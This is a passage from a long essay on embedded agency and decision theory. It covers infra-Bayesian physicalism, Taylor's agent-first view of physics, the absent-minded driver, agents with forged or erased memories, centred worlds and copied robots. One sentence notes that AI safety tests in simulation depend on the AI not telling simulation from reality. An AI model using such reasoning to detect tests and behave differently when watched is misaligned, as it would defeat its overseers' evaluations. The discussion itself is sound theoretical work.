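The next response was that an open-minded agent always gives some probability to surviving death in some form, because every death is the agent's first. If it expects these possible afterlives to be tolerable, it can rank death above a very bad life without violating the principle. On this account, people who prefer death to agony do so because they believe death is not the end. But this is implausible for the many people who are convinced that death is the end and would still prefer it to prolonged torture.

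The last option was to accept the principle and its odd consequences as correct.

Kosoy and Appel also argued that the damage might be small in practice. An AI that adopts a user's goals in a form that satisfies the principle will choose wrongly between destroying everything and something even worse, but by the time it faces that choice, something has already gone terribly wrong. It may also create several unconnected worlds of which only some are good. *Infra-Bayesian physicalism* describes a case where an AI has a reason to do this: it seeks a compromise between Alice and Bob and makes a separate world for each. If Alice's world contains what Bob considers atrocities, the compromise is much worse than the AI estimates, because under the principle an added world can't increase Bob's loss. Kosoy and Appel warned that they might have overlooked other failures. The case of Alice and Bob is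 worrying because an AI that serves many people would have to compromise between them all the time.

### Removing the principle

Kosoy eventually found a repair close to the one the article had rejected, and Ogren worked it out in *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*. In this version, a hypothesis is a belief directly about pairs (y, α). Under the old rule, such a belief had to remain the same when one applied the bridge transform to it with α in the place of the physical state. This forced the belief to allow smaller sets α as well, which means worlds that run more programs. The new rule has two weaker conditions:

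- y is always a member of α;
- if we replace each y with s(y), for any rule s, and delete the cases in which s(y) is not in α, the result still belongs to the belief.

A hypothesis can now include the claim that a program is not running, but it must then leave that program's output uncertain. If α contains both outputs of a program, the hypothesis must allow either to be the true one.

The conditions also limit which programs can run without others. Suppose that, under some hypothesis, the world runs program Q exactly when program P outputs 0. Then Q can run only if P is running too. If Q were running and P were not, α would contain both of P's outputs, so we could change P's output from 0 to 1 without changing α. Since α determines which programs run, Q would still be running even though P now output 1, which the hypothesis excludes. Similarly, if two programs are logically equivalent, the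 world runs both or neither.

The conservative bridge transform turns a belief about physics into a hypothesis of this kind. It starts with the distributions that have the largest possible sets α, then adds everything obtained from them by changing y with some rule s and deleting the excluded cases, along with all mixtures of the results. Ogren proves that this method can produce every hypothesis that meets the two conditions. Kosoy describes the idea as assuming that a program doesn't run unless the hypothesis contains a reason why it must.

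The agent that hates red rooms can now act on the losses we gave it. If nothing in the world depends on what it would do in a room of either colour, it concludes that the world doesn't run it and counts a loss of 0.5 instead of 1. Ogren proves that averages and intersections of hypotheses that meet the two conditions also meet them, whereas Kosoy notes that intersections could break the old rule.

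Kosoy still holds, however, that an agent can learn that a program is running but can't confidently learn that one is not, and that this limits what anyone can prove about the agent's performance. An agent that gives up its existence to avoid red rooms relies on the assumption that programs don't run without a reason, which no evidence could confirm. The assumption seems acceptable in the case of a spoon and a chess program, but a designer should know that the agent's most drastic decisions could depend on it.

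### Putting one agent back

Kosoy also proposed a different way to handle people who don't think like physicalists. In this variant, the AI, which Kosoy calls "transcartesian", still models itself as an ordinary part of the world but treats its user as special.

Each hypothesis now includes a function τ that assigns to every physical state a history of the user's actions and observations. If this history contains an action a after an earlier history h, then the user's source code, G₀, must output a on h. The AI's loss can be any function of the user's history, so the monotonicity principle doesn't apply to it, and a long life of misery can count as worse than a short one.

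The function τ is a bridge rule and brings back the problems of bridge rules. It adds to the length of each hypothesis, so the AI may come to believe that the user lives in a simulation where the translation happens to be short. Kosoy replies that the user would also believe such a hypothesis, so the AI and the user would at least agree. That answers the concern that the AI's beliefs might diverge from the user's, but whoever runs the simulation could then deceive both of them. The function also gives only one history for each physical state, so if there are several copies of the user, it must select one.

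### Starting from the agent

Jessica Taylor, who writes about decision theory and philosophy on LessWrong, reverses the project of recovering agency from physics. Her view, which *Puzzles for Physicalists* calls critical agentialism, is that an agent's observations and free actions are basic and that physics has to be explained in terms of them.

Taylor identifies the meaning of a law with what an agent could do to refute it. An agent can refute "I will take action A" at will by doing something else, so the statement can't be a law for that agent. The same goes for "I will do whatever this program outputs", if the agent can run the program first and then do the opposite. "If I take action A, I will observe O" is different, because the agent can test it only by taking action A and looking. Causal claims work in the same way. Whether someone can refute the claim that a match will light when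 struck depends on whether they can strike it. Similarly, an agent that can choose a height, drop an object and read a camera's record of the fall can refute the law of constant acceleration for that set-up, though not for the whole universe.

The agent can test the claim that it runs on a particular computer C. The claim is false if the agent could adopt a policy under which its observations or actions would at some moment differ from C's. More than one computer could pass this test, so the account allows for copies of the agent.

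Taylor concludes that free choice and determinism are compatible because of what the agent can't know. If the agent could work out in advance what C will do at time t, it could do something else, which would contradict the assumption that C follows fixed rules. But C is the agent's own computer, so by the time it has simulated t steps of itself, time t has passed. A faster computer outside could try to send the agent a prediction in advance. The prediction would then be among the agent's observations, so the outside computer would need its prediction before it could work out how the agent would respond. Kosoy's theory also ties freedom to a kind of ignorance, since its agents can compare policies only while they are uncertain of their own outputs.

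### Why believe in physics?

Taylor's best argument is that our evidence for physics depends on agents. We believe in physics because it predicts the results of experiments, and someone has to carry out those experiments and observe the results. A physicalist who denies that there are observers loses this reason to believe physics, while one who accepts them must explain why some physical events count as observations and others don't. It would be circular to reply that, according to physics, observations are what a certain region of the brain processes, because we needed observations to establish the physics.

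*Puzzles for Physicalists* adds an argument from words like "here" and "this". Replacing "this dog" with "the dog at these coordinates" may not pick out a single dog, because a large enough universe may contain a second Earth with a dog at the same coordinates. We can still refer to things because our references start from where we are. Similarly, a computer can refer to itself by the address 127.0.0.1 without an Internet connection. Someone lost in an amusement park may not know where they are relative to the entrance, but they know that the Ferris wheel is in front of them and can draw a useful map from there. Taylor likewise proposes to locate physics relative to the observer instead of searching for the observer in physics.

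One reader replied with a thought experiment in which a society of intelligent creatures has evolved in the Game of Life and we watch the grid from outside. The creatures talk about their surroundings, consider what might have happened and make decisions, and we can explain all of this by the rule for the cells. Some of them develop theories in which free will or a point of view must be a basic ingredient of reality. We can explain why they came to think so, and we can see that they are wrong. The reader asked why we should suppose that our own case is different.

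Taylor answered that the simulation gives us only a grid of black and white cells at each step. To find creatures, references or decisions in it, we have to match patterns in the grid with concepts we know from using them ourselves. The creatures could say the same about us. Taylor hopes for a shared description in which nobody is special, but thinks each side has to understand its own starting point before it can build one.

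Both sides have a point, because they are answering different questions. The thought experiment is a good argument that a world needs nothing beyond its physics to contain agents. Taylor doesn't dispute this, but correctly replies that somebody has to supply the concept of an agent before anyone can find one in the grid. Another reader objected that "fundamental" has several meanings, and that Taylor had shown only that points of view are fundamental to reference, not to what exists. This seems right. We may have to start from observations to learn about physics even if observations are entirely physical, just as we learn about the early universe from present-day telescopes.

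The same reader suggested that automatic recording devices could do most of the observing. Taylor replied that we would then need a physical account of what a recording device is, since in some sense a rock records things too. The accounts of memory by Wolpert and Kipper and by Gonda and colleagues partly provide this, but they rely on assumptions about the device's past or on a theorist's choice of which variable is the record. Infra-Bayesian physicalism has a more direct answer to the charge of circularity. It defines an observation as running G on a history, so nobody has to single out a brain region. But an agent that uses this definition still has to start with G, which is close to Taylor's point about starting from oneself.

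Taylor later tried out a much more austere position, which drops free will and real alternatives and adds nothing to physics that the evidence doesn't require. It replaces the question "Why should I believe in physics?" with a statistical claim, for instance that most agents in the universe who follow a certain rule for weighing evidence reach correct conclusions. Taylor didn't endorse every part of this position but moved towards it. A physicalist can accept the new claim because it singles out no observer, but checking it would still require a way to tell which parts of the universe are agents.

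## How should an agent act when its memory may be wrong?

An agent's choice can depend only on the memory it has, whether or not that memory is accurate. A robot with a planted memory runs the same program on the same input as a robot whose memory is true, so both will do the same thing. Advice that begins "if your memory is false" therefore can't help either of them.

### Policies on memory states

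We can allow for unreliable memory by replacing the histories in the agent-environment model with a set M of memory states. A policy is then a map π: M → A, where A is the set of actions, or a map from M to probability distributions over A if the agent can randomise. The laws of the world determine how one memory state leads to the next, so we need no special rule for forgetting.

Suppose a robot's memory can be blank, red or green. When it is blank, the robot looks at a lamp, which is equally likely to be red or green, and stores the colour. At each tick after that, a power cut wipes the memory with probability ¼.

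| memory now | blank next | red next | green next |
|---|---|---|---|
| blank | 0 | ½ | ½ |
| red | ¼ | ¾ | 0 |
| green | ¼ | 0 | ¾ |

The same table can also represent false memories. If a fault turned a stored red into a green once in a hundred ticks, the middle row would be 0.25, 0.74 and 0.01.

In the long run, this robot's memory is blank on one tick in five. Only the first of those ticks is the start of its life, but the robot has to follow the same rule on all of them. A policy in the standard model could act differently after a wipe than at the start, because the true history is longer by then. The robot can't follow such a policy, since it has lost the information that separates the two cases. Kosoy remarked in a discussion of erasure that the history in the standard model can only be the remembered history. But a wipe shortens the remembered history, and histories in the standard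 model can only grow. To describe a wipe, we have to make the memory part of the world's state.

Orseau and Ring's *Memory Issues of Intelligent Agents* modifies AIXI's framework so that the environment writes the agent's next memory state. It shows that some environments require random behaviour. In its example, the environment records the agent's second action and keeps the agent's memory the same as long as the agent repeats that action. Any other action earns a reward of 1. An agent with one fixed action per memory state, such as AIXI, repeats the same action forever and receives no reward. An agent that chooses between two actions with equal probability receives an average reward of ½ per step.

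### The absent-minded driver

The best-known problem about forgetful agents comes from the economists Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*. A driver sits in a bar and plans the trip home. The first highway exit leads to a disastrous area, with a payoff of 0. The second leads home, with a payoff of 4. A driver who passes both exits spends the night in a motel, with a payoff of 1. The two intersections look the same, and at the second the driver won't remember having passed the first, so the driver is in the same memory state at both.

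Always exiting gives 0 and always continuing gives 1, so no fixed action gets the driver home. Suppose instead that the driver continues with probability p at each intersection. The expected payoff is

4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p²,

which is highest at p = 2/3, where it equals 4/3. Piccione and Rubinstein reserve the word "absentmindedness" for cases where an agent can meet the same situation twice on one path without noticing. They prove that randomising can beat every fixed plan only in such cases.

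Now suppose the driver follows this plan and arrives at an intersection. On average, three trips include three visits to the first intersection and two to the second, so the driver's credence in being at the first should be 3/5. Let α be this credence, and suppose the driver considers a new probability q for this intersection and any later one. The expected payoff is

α(4q − 3q²) + (1 − α)(4 − 3q),

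which is highest at q = (7α − 3)/(6α). For α = 3/5, this gives q = 1/3. The driver expects 1.8 from the new probability and 1.6 from the old one. This is odd, because the driver's preferences haven't changed and the driver knew in the bar that an intersection would come. Moreover, a driver who switches to 1/3 at every intersection gets only 1 on average, no more than by always continuing.

The calculation applies the new probability to the present and the future, but the old one to the past. A driver at the second intersection would have reasoned the same way at the first and continued with probability 1/3, so the credence should be 3/4. The best probability is then 1/2, which changes the credence again. Repeating these steps leads to 4/9, which is the best probability given the credence it implies. Piccione and Rubinstein call this strategy time consistent, although its average payoff is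 only about 1.19.

One could instead let the credence vary with q from the start, by setting α = 1/(1 + q). The expected payoff then becomes (8q − 6q²)/(1 + q), which peaks at about q = 0.53. Some people defend this figure, but a reader of the forum post *the absent minded driver* objected that it counts some trips twice. Every trip that earns anything reaches both intersections, so the numerator is twice the expected payoff per trip. The denominator is the average number of intersections per trip. A driver who chooses 0.53 therefore maximises the average payoff per intersection, and gets about 1.28 per trip.

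### Does the driver control both choices?

Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, deny that there is a paradox. They argue that the driver can determine only the action at the present intersection and has to take the action at the other one as given. To test the original plan, we assume that the driver continues with probability 2/3 at the other intersection, and compare the two actions available now:

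- exiting gives 3/5 × 0 + 2/5 × 4 = 1.6;
- continuing gives 3/5 × (1/3 × 4 + 2/3 × 1) + 2/5 × 1 = 1.6.

Since both actions are equally good, the driver has no reason to depart from the plan. Piccione and Rubinstein had presented the same calculation as one possible approach, and proved that in any problem of this kind it gives the agent no reason to depart from the best plan.

The test depends on the credence of 3/5. We could instead divide the probability of each whole trip equally among the intersections it reaches. One third of trips end at the first exit and two thirds reach both intersections, so the credence in being at the first would be 1/3 + 1/3 = 2/3. Exiting would then give an expected payoff of 4/3 and continuing 5/3, so the driver would abandon the plan.

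A person who bets using credences of this second type can also lose money. Suppose a coin decides whether someone acts once or, without noticing, twice. This method gives each case a credence of ½ whenever the person acts. The person will then accept a bet that wins $1.10 if there is one occasion and loses $1 if there are two. But if there are two occasions, the person accepts the bet twice and loses $2, so the average loss is 45 cents.

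*The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 1997) replied that the assumption of separate control is plausible but not compulsory. It asked why a driver should treat a change of action as a one-off when identical circumstances will come up again. It also imagined a program that chooses the driver's action and then offers to replace itself. Suppose the current program makes the driver continue with probability 2/3, while the replacement would use probability 1/3 here and at any later intersection, with no further offers. A driver who assumes that they declined any earlier offer expects a payoff of 1.8 from accepting and 1.6 from declining, so the conflict seems to return.

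However, the offer changes the problem, because a replaced program is a record that survives until the next intersection. A planner in the bar who knew about the offer would use it too. If the driver accepts with probability ¼ whenever the offer appears, the average payoff is 1.375, which is more than 4/3. The old plan was no longer the best one, so the driver was right to want to leave it. Whether a driver can control later choices thus depends on what physically carries over from one intersection to the next. Once the model includes this, the best plan passes the test again.

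### Stable policies that are not the best

Passing the test doesn't guarantee that a policy is good. Suppose a forgetful robot has to choose between a left and a right button twice. It earns 2 for pressing right both times, 1 for pressing left both times, and nothing for mixing them. Always pressing left is stable because changing a single press would reduce the payoff to 0, even though always pressing right earns twice as much. *The absent minded driver* points out the opposite problem for a driver who can't randomise. Always continuing is the best available plan, but neither fixed action passes the test. *Imperfect-Recall Games* (2024) proves that every game of this kind has at least one stable strategy if agents can randomise.

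Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall*, treat such problems as maximizing a polynomial. The polynomial gives the expected payoff in terms of the probabilities of the actions, like 4p − 3p² for the driver, and its slope is the gain from a single deviation. A policy is stable if no small change to it raises the expected payoff, though a very different policy may have a higher one. Finding the best policy is NP-hard, so no known method does it efficiently in all cases.

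Tewolde and colleagues tested several methods on 61 problems. A commercial solver that guarantees the best policy failed on all but tiny examples. Regret matching, a method that shifts probability towards actions that would have done better so far, found stable policies much faster than the usual gradient methods, often by orders of magnitude, and its policies were at least as good. An agent with a large problem may therefore have to settle for a stable policy without knowing how far it is from the best.

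Some of these problems arise because designers want an agent to forget. For example, a safety test in simulation works only if the AI can't tell the simulation from the real world, so it must not remember whether it has been in a simulation before. A medical system that looks for blood donors might have to delete what it learned about unsuitable candidates.

Suppose a driver forgets only partially, recognising the first intersection when there but unable to tell at the second which one it is. Board studies such cases in *The Not-So-Absent-Minded Driver* and finds that the best plan may fail the test of single deviations, and that an agent with more information may do worse. The two intersections put this driver in different memory states, so not recognising an intersection as the first is a sign of being at the second, but the driver fails to draw that inference.

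### Learning the rules of a forgotten trip

All these solutions assume that the driver knows the map and the payoffs. Kosoy holds that a decision problem is meaningful only if an agent can learn its rules. An agent can usually do this by facing the same problem repeatedly, but repetition doesn't help a driver who remembers nothing of earlier trips. Kosoy therefore lets the driver remember each intersection with a small probability ε, and always remember whether the trip ended at home.

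Since the driver's history contains only what the driver remembers, most choices on the road now look like somebody else's. But whoever made them acted exactly as the driver would have, like a predictor that simulates the driver. Kosoy accordingly translates the repeated trip into a problem with three cases:

- With probability 1 − 2ε, a predictor makes both choices by simulating the driver.
- With probability ε, the driver chooses at the first intersection and the predictor chooses at the second.
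- With probability ε, the driver chooses at the second intersection and the predictor chooses at the first.

The chance of remembering both intersections is small enough to ignore. According to Kosoy, an infra-Bayesian agent can learn the best plan, which is to continue with probability 2/3. Its learning time grows in proportion to 1/ε, and it never learns if ε is zero. If the agent needs fifty remembered choices, for example, it has to pass about 5,000 intersections when ε is 0.01 and about 50,000 when ε is 0.001.

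Kosoy outlined this argument in a short reply without a detailed proof. The principle behind it is also open to dispute, because a designer could program the map into the driver, and the problem would then have an answer even if the driver made only one trip. A driver could also learn without remembering intersections. One who picked a probability in the bar each evening, and remembered that choice and where the trip ended, could find the best probability by trial and error. In that version, though, the driver makes the decision in the bar and only carries it out on the road.

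One can also translate in the other direction and turn a problem about a predictor into one about a forgetful driver. In Newcomb's problem, a predictor has put $1,000,000 in a closed box if it expects you to take only that box, and nothing if it expects you to take a visible $1,000 as well. An agent that considers only what its action causes will take both, because the prediction is already in the past. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, start from the idea that such an agent might itself be the predictor's simulation. If it gives this a credence of ½, taking only the closed box is better by

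0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500.

Like the driver, this agent makes the same choice at two points and can't tell which one it is at. Cooper and colleagues prove that for a wide range of predictors, the best plan is one of the policies that an agent with suitable credences would find stable. Their method requires the predictor's response to change smoothly as the agent's probabilities change. If the response jumps at some threshold, sometimes no reasonable assignment of credences makes the best plan stable.

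### Doubting every memory at once

Occasional errors don't prevent learning. Suppose a lamp is either always red or always green, and each stored colour is wrong with probability 0.2, independently of the others. If the robot remembers seven reds and three greens, the evidence favours a red lamp by 4⁴, or 256 to 1. But suppose somebody may have forged all ten entries. If the forger can imitate genuine memories well, the robot can't tell from the pattern whether they are forged, and a thousand more entries wouldn't help.

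Orseau and Ring asked how much of this an agent with unlimited computing power could detect. The agent can prove that a memory is false if it contains an action the agent would not have taken, which is also one of Kosoy and Appel's tests. But an environment can easily avoid this test by repeatedly letting the memory grow by ten steps, deleting the last five, and changing the latest remaining observation. Every recorded action still fits the agent's policy, while the number of alterations keeps growing.

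A reliable clock would expose this trick, because the memory would be too short. Orseau and Ring argue that the clock would not protect an agent whose behaviour eventually becomes predictable, such as one that maximises reward and stops exploring. An environment that can predict the agent can prepare two histories of the right length and switch between them. An agent that always seeks new knowledge should be harder to deceive, because its actions remain unpredictable. Orseau and Ring expect only a finite number of undetected changes for such an agent, although their argument doesn't exclude forgeries made by systematically rewriting a true memory. Encrypting the memory helps only if the environment lets the agent control what is stored.

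If an agent distrusts everything it remembers, it doesn't know how long it has existed. Orseau and Ring suggest that it should ask how often each possible environment would produce its present memory state. Because a state may recur forever, they give later moments less weight. Suppose that in environment A the agent's memory is blank only at the first tick, while in environment B it is always blank. If each tick has half the weight of the one before, the first tick has half the total weight, so a blank memory favours B by 2 to 1. If each tick has 99 percent of the weight of the one before, a blank memory favours B by 100 to 1. The agent's conclusion depends heavily on how quickly the weights shrink, which its evidence can't determine.

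This kind of doubt also rules out a general guarantee that the agent will eventually do nearly as well as if it had known from the start which world it was in. For example, the robot might be in either of two worlds. In the first, the lamp is always red, the robot's memory is accurate, and the robot should open the left box. In the second, the lamp is always green and the robot should open the right box, but a fault stores every green as red and falsifies any memory of what was in the boxes. The robot has the same memory states in both worlds, so it opens the left box with the same probability in both. In at least one of them, it will be wrong at least half the time, however long it runs. Kosoy and Appel's fair rule avoids this problem because it does not blame the agent for what it does on a false memory.

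Philosophers disagree about whether an agent with accurate memories is still in a better position. In Frank Arntzenius's example, a coin toss decides whether a traveller goes to Shangri La through the mountains or by sea. Anyone who goes by sea has their memories replaced on arrival with false ones of the mountains. A traveller who really came through the mountains was certain of this on the way, but on arrival apparently has to admit that they would have the same memories either way. Weatherson (2015), in *Memory, Belief and Time*, uses a variant of this case to argue that our evidence doesn't depend only on our present state. A fact we learned can remain part of our evidence, so we don't always have to infer the past from how things seem now. This may be the right account of what the traveller knows, but if the traveller's memory state is the same after either route, the difference in evidence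 can't make them act differently.

An agent can act sensibly without knowing whether its memory is false. Suppose a robot is 90 percent sure that somebody forged its memory. If the memory is forged, both boxes are equally good, and if it is real, the left box is better by 1. Opening the left box is then better by 0.1 on average, so the robot should act as if it trusted its memory. The same reasoning applies if the agent might be a Boltzmann brain, since a brain that exists only for a moment has nothing to gain from any choice. This reasoning isn't enough to decide what to do if a forger, like the earlier prankster, makes it harmful to act on a false memory.

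The agent can also protect its memory in advance. Orseau and Ring note that an agent whose memory is part of the environment can influence that memory only by influencing the environment. The robot with three memory states, for example, could install a battery that reduces the chance of a wipe from 1/4 to 1/20 per tick. Its memory would then be blank on one tick in 21 instead of one in 5.

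## What should an agent expect to see if it can be copied?

Suppose two robots run the same program, have the same memories and stand in identical rooms. At the next tick, a lamp will turn red in the left room and green in the right one. Both robots know this, along with every other physical fact about the two rooms, but neither knows which colour it will see. The complete physical description doesn't help, because it contains two robots in the same memory state and nothing in it identifies either as "me".

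Much of the philosophical debate about this kind of ignorance goes back to examples by David Lewis and John Perry, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Locating Beliefs* (2022) sets out in detail. Lewis imagined two gods who know everything that is true of their world. One lives on the tallest mountain and throws down manna, and the other lives on the coldest mountain and throws down thunderbolts. Perhaps because they see every part of the world equally well, neither knows which of the two he is. A god who found out would learn something, but not a new truth about the world, since he already knew all of those.

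Perry gives a more everyday example. He once followed a trail of sugar around a supermarket counter to tell the shopper with the torn sack that he was making a mess. The trail got thicker with every lap, until Perry realised that he was the shopper. He had believed all along that the shopper with the torn sack was making a mess, so he kept walking. He stopped when he came to believe "I am making a mess". Believing that John Perry was making a mess would not have stopped him if he had forgotten his own name.

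Such beliefs matter even when nobody is ignorant of anything. In another of Perry's cases, two hikers agree that a bear is attacking one of them. The hiker under attack curls up and the other runs for help. Both act sensibly on the same picture of the world, but they do different things because they occupy different places in it.

### Centred worlds

A centred world is a possible world together with a marked individual and a time. We can represent an ordinary belief by the set of possible worlds that the believer hasn't ruled out, and a belief about oneself by a set of centred worlds. The two gods have each ruled out all but one possible world, but that world gives two centred worlds, one marked at each god. A god who learns that he throws manna rules out one centred world but no possible world. The robot that sees a red lamp does the same. *Self-Location and Other-Location* (Ninan, 2013)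 describes possible worlds as ways the universe might be and centred worlds as ways an individual might be.

Philosophers usually credit this idea to Lewis, but Liao (2012) argues in *What Are Centered Worlds?* that the conception widely attributed to Lewis has problems and is not his.

Robert Stalnaker gives a different account, which the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz compares with Lewis's. For Stalnaker, a complete description of the world specifies which particular individual has which qualities, for instance that this very god, and not an exact duplicate, lives on the tallest mountain. A god who knew all that would know who he was, so Lewis's gods can't exist as described. This may be a good account of what people believe, but it is little help in recovering an observer from physics. The rules for the thermostat's four digits, for example, specify only which digits are 0 and which are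 1, so we would have to add by hand the marker that says which thermostat is "this very one".

### Are first-personal facts extra facts?

When Alice looks at a red lamp and says "I am seeing red", most philosophers take her to be expressing the ordinary fact that Alice is seeing red at that moment. The word "I" belongs to her way of representing the fact. A minority holds that there is also a first-personal fact, which obtains from where Alice stands and which no description of Alice from outside includes. DeBrota and List (2026), in *Consciousness, Quantum Mechanics, and the Limits of Scientific Objectivism*, show what the minority view costs. It conflicts with three assumptions that most scientists and philosophers make without stating them:

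- reality consists of one world;
- the facts of any world fit together coherently;
- these facts hold outright, and not merely relative to something.

Suppose that first-personal facts exist and that Alice and Bob are both conscious. Alice is seeing red, and Bob is looking at a green lamp. Then it is a fact that I am seeing red, and also a fact that I am not. If both facts hold without qualification, they can't belong to one coherent world. Adding "from Alice's perspective" and "from Bob's perspective" removes the contradiction, but it turns them into third-person facts, because everyone can agree that Alice sees red from Alice's perspective.

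Someone who accepts first-personal facts therefore has to give something up. They could hold that only one conscious subject exists, which few people want to believe, or that some facts hold only relative to a subject. They could also accept that reality is coherent only in fragments, or that it consists of many subjective worlds. DeBrota and List object that relative facts leave out what the view was meant to capture, because a list of what each person experiences from their own perspective doesn't settle which person I am. They report that most of the few philosophers who accept first-personal facts choose the view that reality is fragmented, while the dominant response is still to deny that such facts exist. DeBrota and List think quantum mechanics gives similar reasons to question the three assumptions, and that giving one up would look arbitrary if consciousness were the only reason.

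The proof doesn't settle whether first-personal facts exist, and neither do the examples of the gods and the shopper. The examples show only that an agent needs beliefs that third-person sentences don't express. Similarly, a map can show the whole landscape without showing where its reader is standing. The case for first-personal facts has to rest on consciousness, about which intuitions differ. An agent can choose an action without resolving this dispute, since it needs beliefs about its own place in the world on either view.

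Centred worlds specify the possibilities an agent should be uncertain about, but not how likely each one is. Equal probabilities seem natural for the two robots, but the right probabilities are much less obvious if robots can multiply.

### When true memories are a biased sample

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI and rationality, raised a puzzle about what subjective probability means when someone can copy or modify minds. Kosoy proposed an answer using a model in which the environment can copy robots.

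In the standard model of a decision process, a state and an action determine the probabilities of the next state. In Kosoy's model, they determine the probabilities of a whole collection of next states, one for each successor of the robot. In symbols, the transition rule is

T: A × S → Δ(ℕ^S),

where A is the set of actions and S the set of states. An element of ℕ^S specifies how many successors are in each state, and Δ stands for probability distributions over such elements. Every successor remembers the robot's whole history and adds its own state to it. All robots follow the same policy.

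Suppose that at every tick each robot has a 10 percent chance of seeing a lamp flash, and that each robot that sees a flash is replaced by ten copies that remember it. Of 100 robots, 10 see a flash and become 100, while the other 90 remain 90. So 100 of the 190 robots, or about 53 percent, remember a flash. The same happens at every tick, so a typical robot will eventually remember flashes on more than half of all ticks. These memories are all true, but together they are a biased sample of the lamp's behavior. A robot that didn't know about the copying would overestimate the chance of a flash by a factor of about five.

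### One robot becomes many

Kosoy's first worked example has two states, s₀ and s₁, and only one action, so there is nothing to decide. A robot in s₀ becomes one robot in s₁. A robot in s₁ becomes two robots, one in s₀ and one in s₁. The population starts with one robot in s₀.

| step | what the robots alive remember | share whose memory begins s₀ s₁ s₁ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | s₀s₁ | none yet |
| 2 | s₀s₁s₀ and s₀s₁s₁ | 1/2 |
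| 3 | s₀s₁s₀s₁, s₀s₁s₁s₀ and s₀s₁s₁s₁ | 2/3 |
| 4 | five different histories | 3/5 |
| 5 | eight different histories | 5/8 |

The share changes because the robot in s₁ at step 2 has more descendants at step 3 than the robot in s₀. No later event alters what happened at step 2, but what a randomly picked robot is likely to remember of it depends on when we pick the robot.

This conflicts with the agent-environment model, where the probability that a hypothesis gives the history s₀s₁s₁ must equal the probability that a longer history begins this way. This probability must be 1/2 to fit the robots alive at step 2, but 2/3 to fit those alive at step 3. Kosoy first concluded that no ordinary hypothesis would work, and was unsure whether the shares settle quickly enough for a robot to learn them. She later corrected herself, because one ordinary hypothesis does work in the long run in this example.

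To find it, let v₀ and v₁ be the relative numbers of distant descendants of a robot now in s₀ and of one now in s₁, and let λ be the factor by which the population eventually grows at each step. A robot in s₀ has the descendants of one robot in s₁, and a robot in s₁ has those of one robot in each state, so

- v₁ = λv₀;
- v₀ + v₁ = λv₁.

Together these give λ² = λ + 1, so λ is about 1.618, the golden ratio. If we set v₀ to 1, then v₁ is also about 1.618. Among robots alive much later, the probability of remembering s₀ after a given s₁ is therefore 1/(1 + 1.618), or about 0.38, and the probability of remembering another s₁ is about 0.62. After s₀, the next state is always s₁.

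The pair (v₀, v₁) is the leading eigenvector of the table of expected successors, meaning that one step multiplies both entries by the same factor, the largest possible one. In general, the subjective probability of moving from state s to state t is

P(t | s) = N(t | s) · v_t / Σ_u N(u | s) · v_u,

where N(t | s) is the expected number of successors in t of a robot in s. The Perron–Frobenius theorem guarantees that a suitable vector v exists and is unique apart from its scale, provided that there are finitely many states and each can eventually lead to every other. For populations without choices, this part of Kosoy's account therefore rests on a proved theorem.

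Every robot in s₁ always leaves exactly one successor in each state, so nothing in this example happens by chance, and the 0.38 and 0.62 come entirely from counting robots. They describe only the older part of a robot's memory. Of the robots that were in s₁ one step ago, half are now in s₀, and for transitions a step earlier the shares are 1/3 and 2/3. The difference matters little in Kosoy's model, because earlier experiences count for more in a robot's utility and she judges a policy by robots that live long after those experiences.

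### Can we just put the memory into the state?

A reader objected that the problem disappears if we treat each complete memory as a state. A robot in the memory state s₀s₁ then becomes one robot in s₀s₁s₀ and one in s₀s₁s₁, and ordinary probability theory gives the share of robots in each memory state at any step. Kosoy replied that her robots already remember their histories, so the objection changes nothing. We can describe any environment this way if we allow infinitely many states. She was asking instead for a hypothesis in the agent-environment model that a typical late robot will have learned from its own memories.

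In the reader's version, we can compute the population at every step, but this describes all the robots together, in the third person. It doesn't determine what any one robot should predict from its own experience, so Kosoy's reply is right about what a robot can learn.

The reader also pointed out that once the robots have split, each knows its own history, so none can be 50 percent sure that it remembers s₀s₁s₁. Kosoy only asked what this meant, but the point is fair. A robot can use the shares in advance, to predict what its successors will remember, or afterwards, to judge which rules would make memories like its own typical, but the shares don't represent any robot's uncertainty about its own past. The reader suggested a clearer example, in which a robot copies itself whenever it wins a lottery, and eventually withdrew the objection after realising that the objection assumed a different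 kind of goal.

### When later actions change the apparent past

The eigenvector method fails once robots can choose. Kosoy's second example again has two states, but three actions:

- action a turns a robot in s₀ into two robots in s₀, and leaves a robot in s₁ as it is;
- action b turns a robot in s₁ into two robots in s₁, and leaves a robot in s₀ as it is;
- action c works like a fair coin, leaving one robot that is in s₀ or s₁ with equal probability.

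Suppose 600 robots take action c. About 300 end up in s₀ and 300 in s₁. If all of them then take action a, there are 600 robots in s₀ and 300 in s₁, so two thirds of the population remember that the coin landed on s₀. If they take action b instead, one third do. Repeating c and a forever keeps this fraction at 2/3, and repeating c and b keeps it at 1/3.

The coin was fair in both cases, and the robots chose between a and b only after it had landed. But the chance of s₀ that a typical robot infers from its memory depends on that later choice. In the agent-environment model, the probability of an observation can't depend on later actions, so this two-state example proves that no single hypothesis of this kind can be right about both policies.

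The effect can be much larger. Robots can always copy themselves by taking a in s₀ and b in s₁, and can always avoid it by doing the reverse. Suppose the robots that remember s₀ from the first coin toss copy themselves in ten later rounds, and the others never do. The first group will then outnumber the second by 1,024 to 1, and 99.9 percent of the population will remember that the first toss of a fair coin landed on s₀.

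A robot's observations therefore depend on what it will do, as in Newcomb's problem. Kosoy considers it known that infra-Bayesian agents can learn such environments, and very probable but unproved that ordinary Bayesian agents can't.

### An adversary who guesses the policy

When Kosoy explained infra-Bayesian decisions to Filan, she pictured an adversary who picks the worst distribution in the agent's set. In the model of copied robots, she calls the adversary Murphy, and a hypothesis describes what Murphy may do:

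1. Murphy picks a time n and guesses the policy that the robots follow until then.
2. A simulation runs the population forward to time n under the guessed policy.
3. Murphy draws one history at random from the robots alive at that time.
4. The agent then receives the observations in that history, one after another.
5. If the agent ever takes an action that differs from the one in the history, it goes to "Nirvana", an imaginary state with the highest possible reward. It also goes there after time n.

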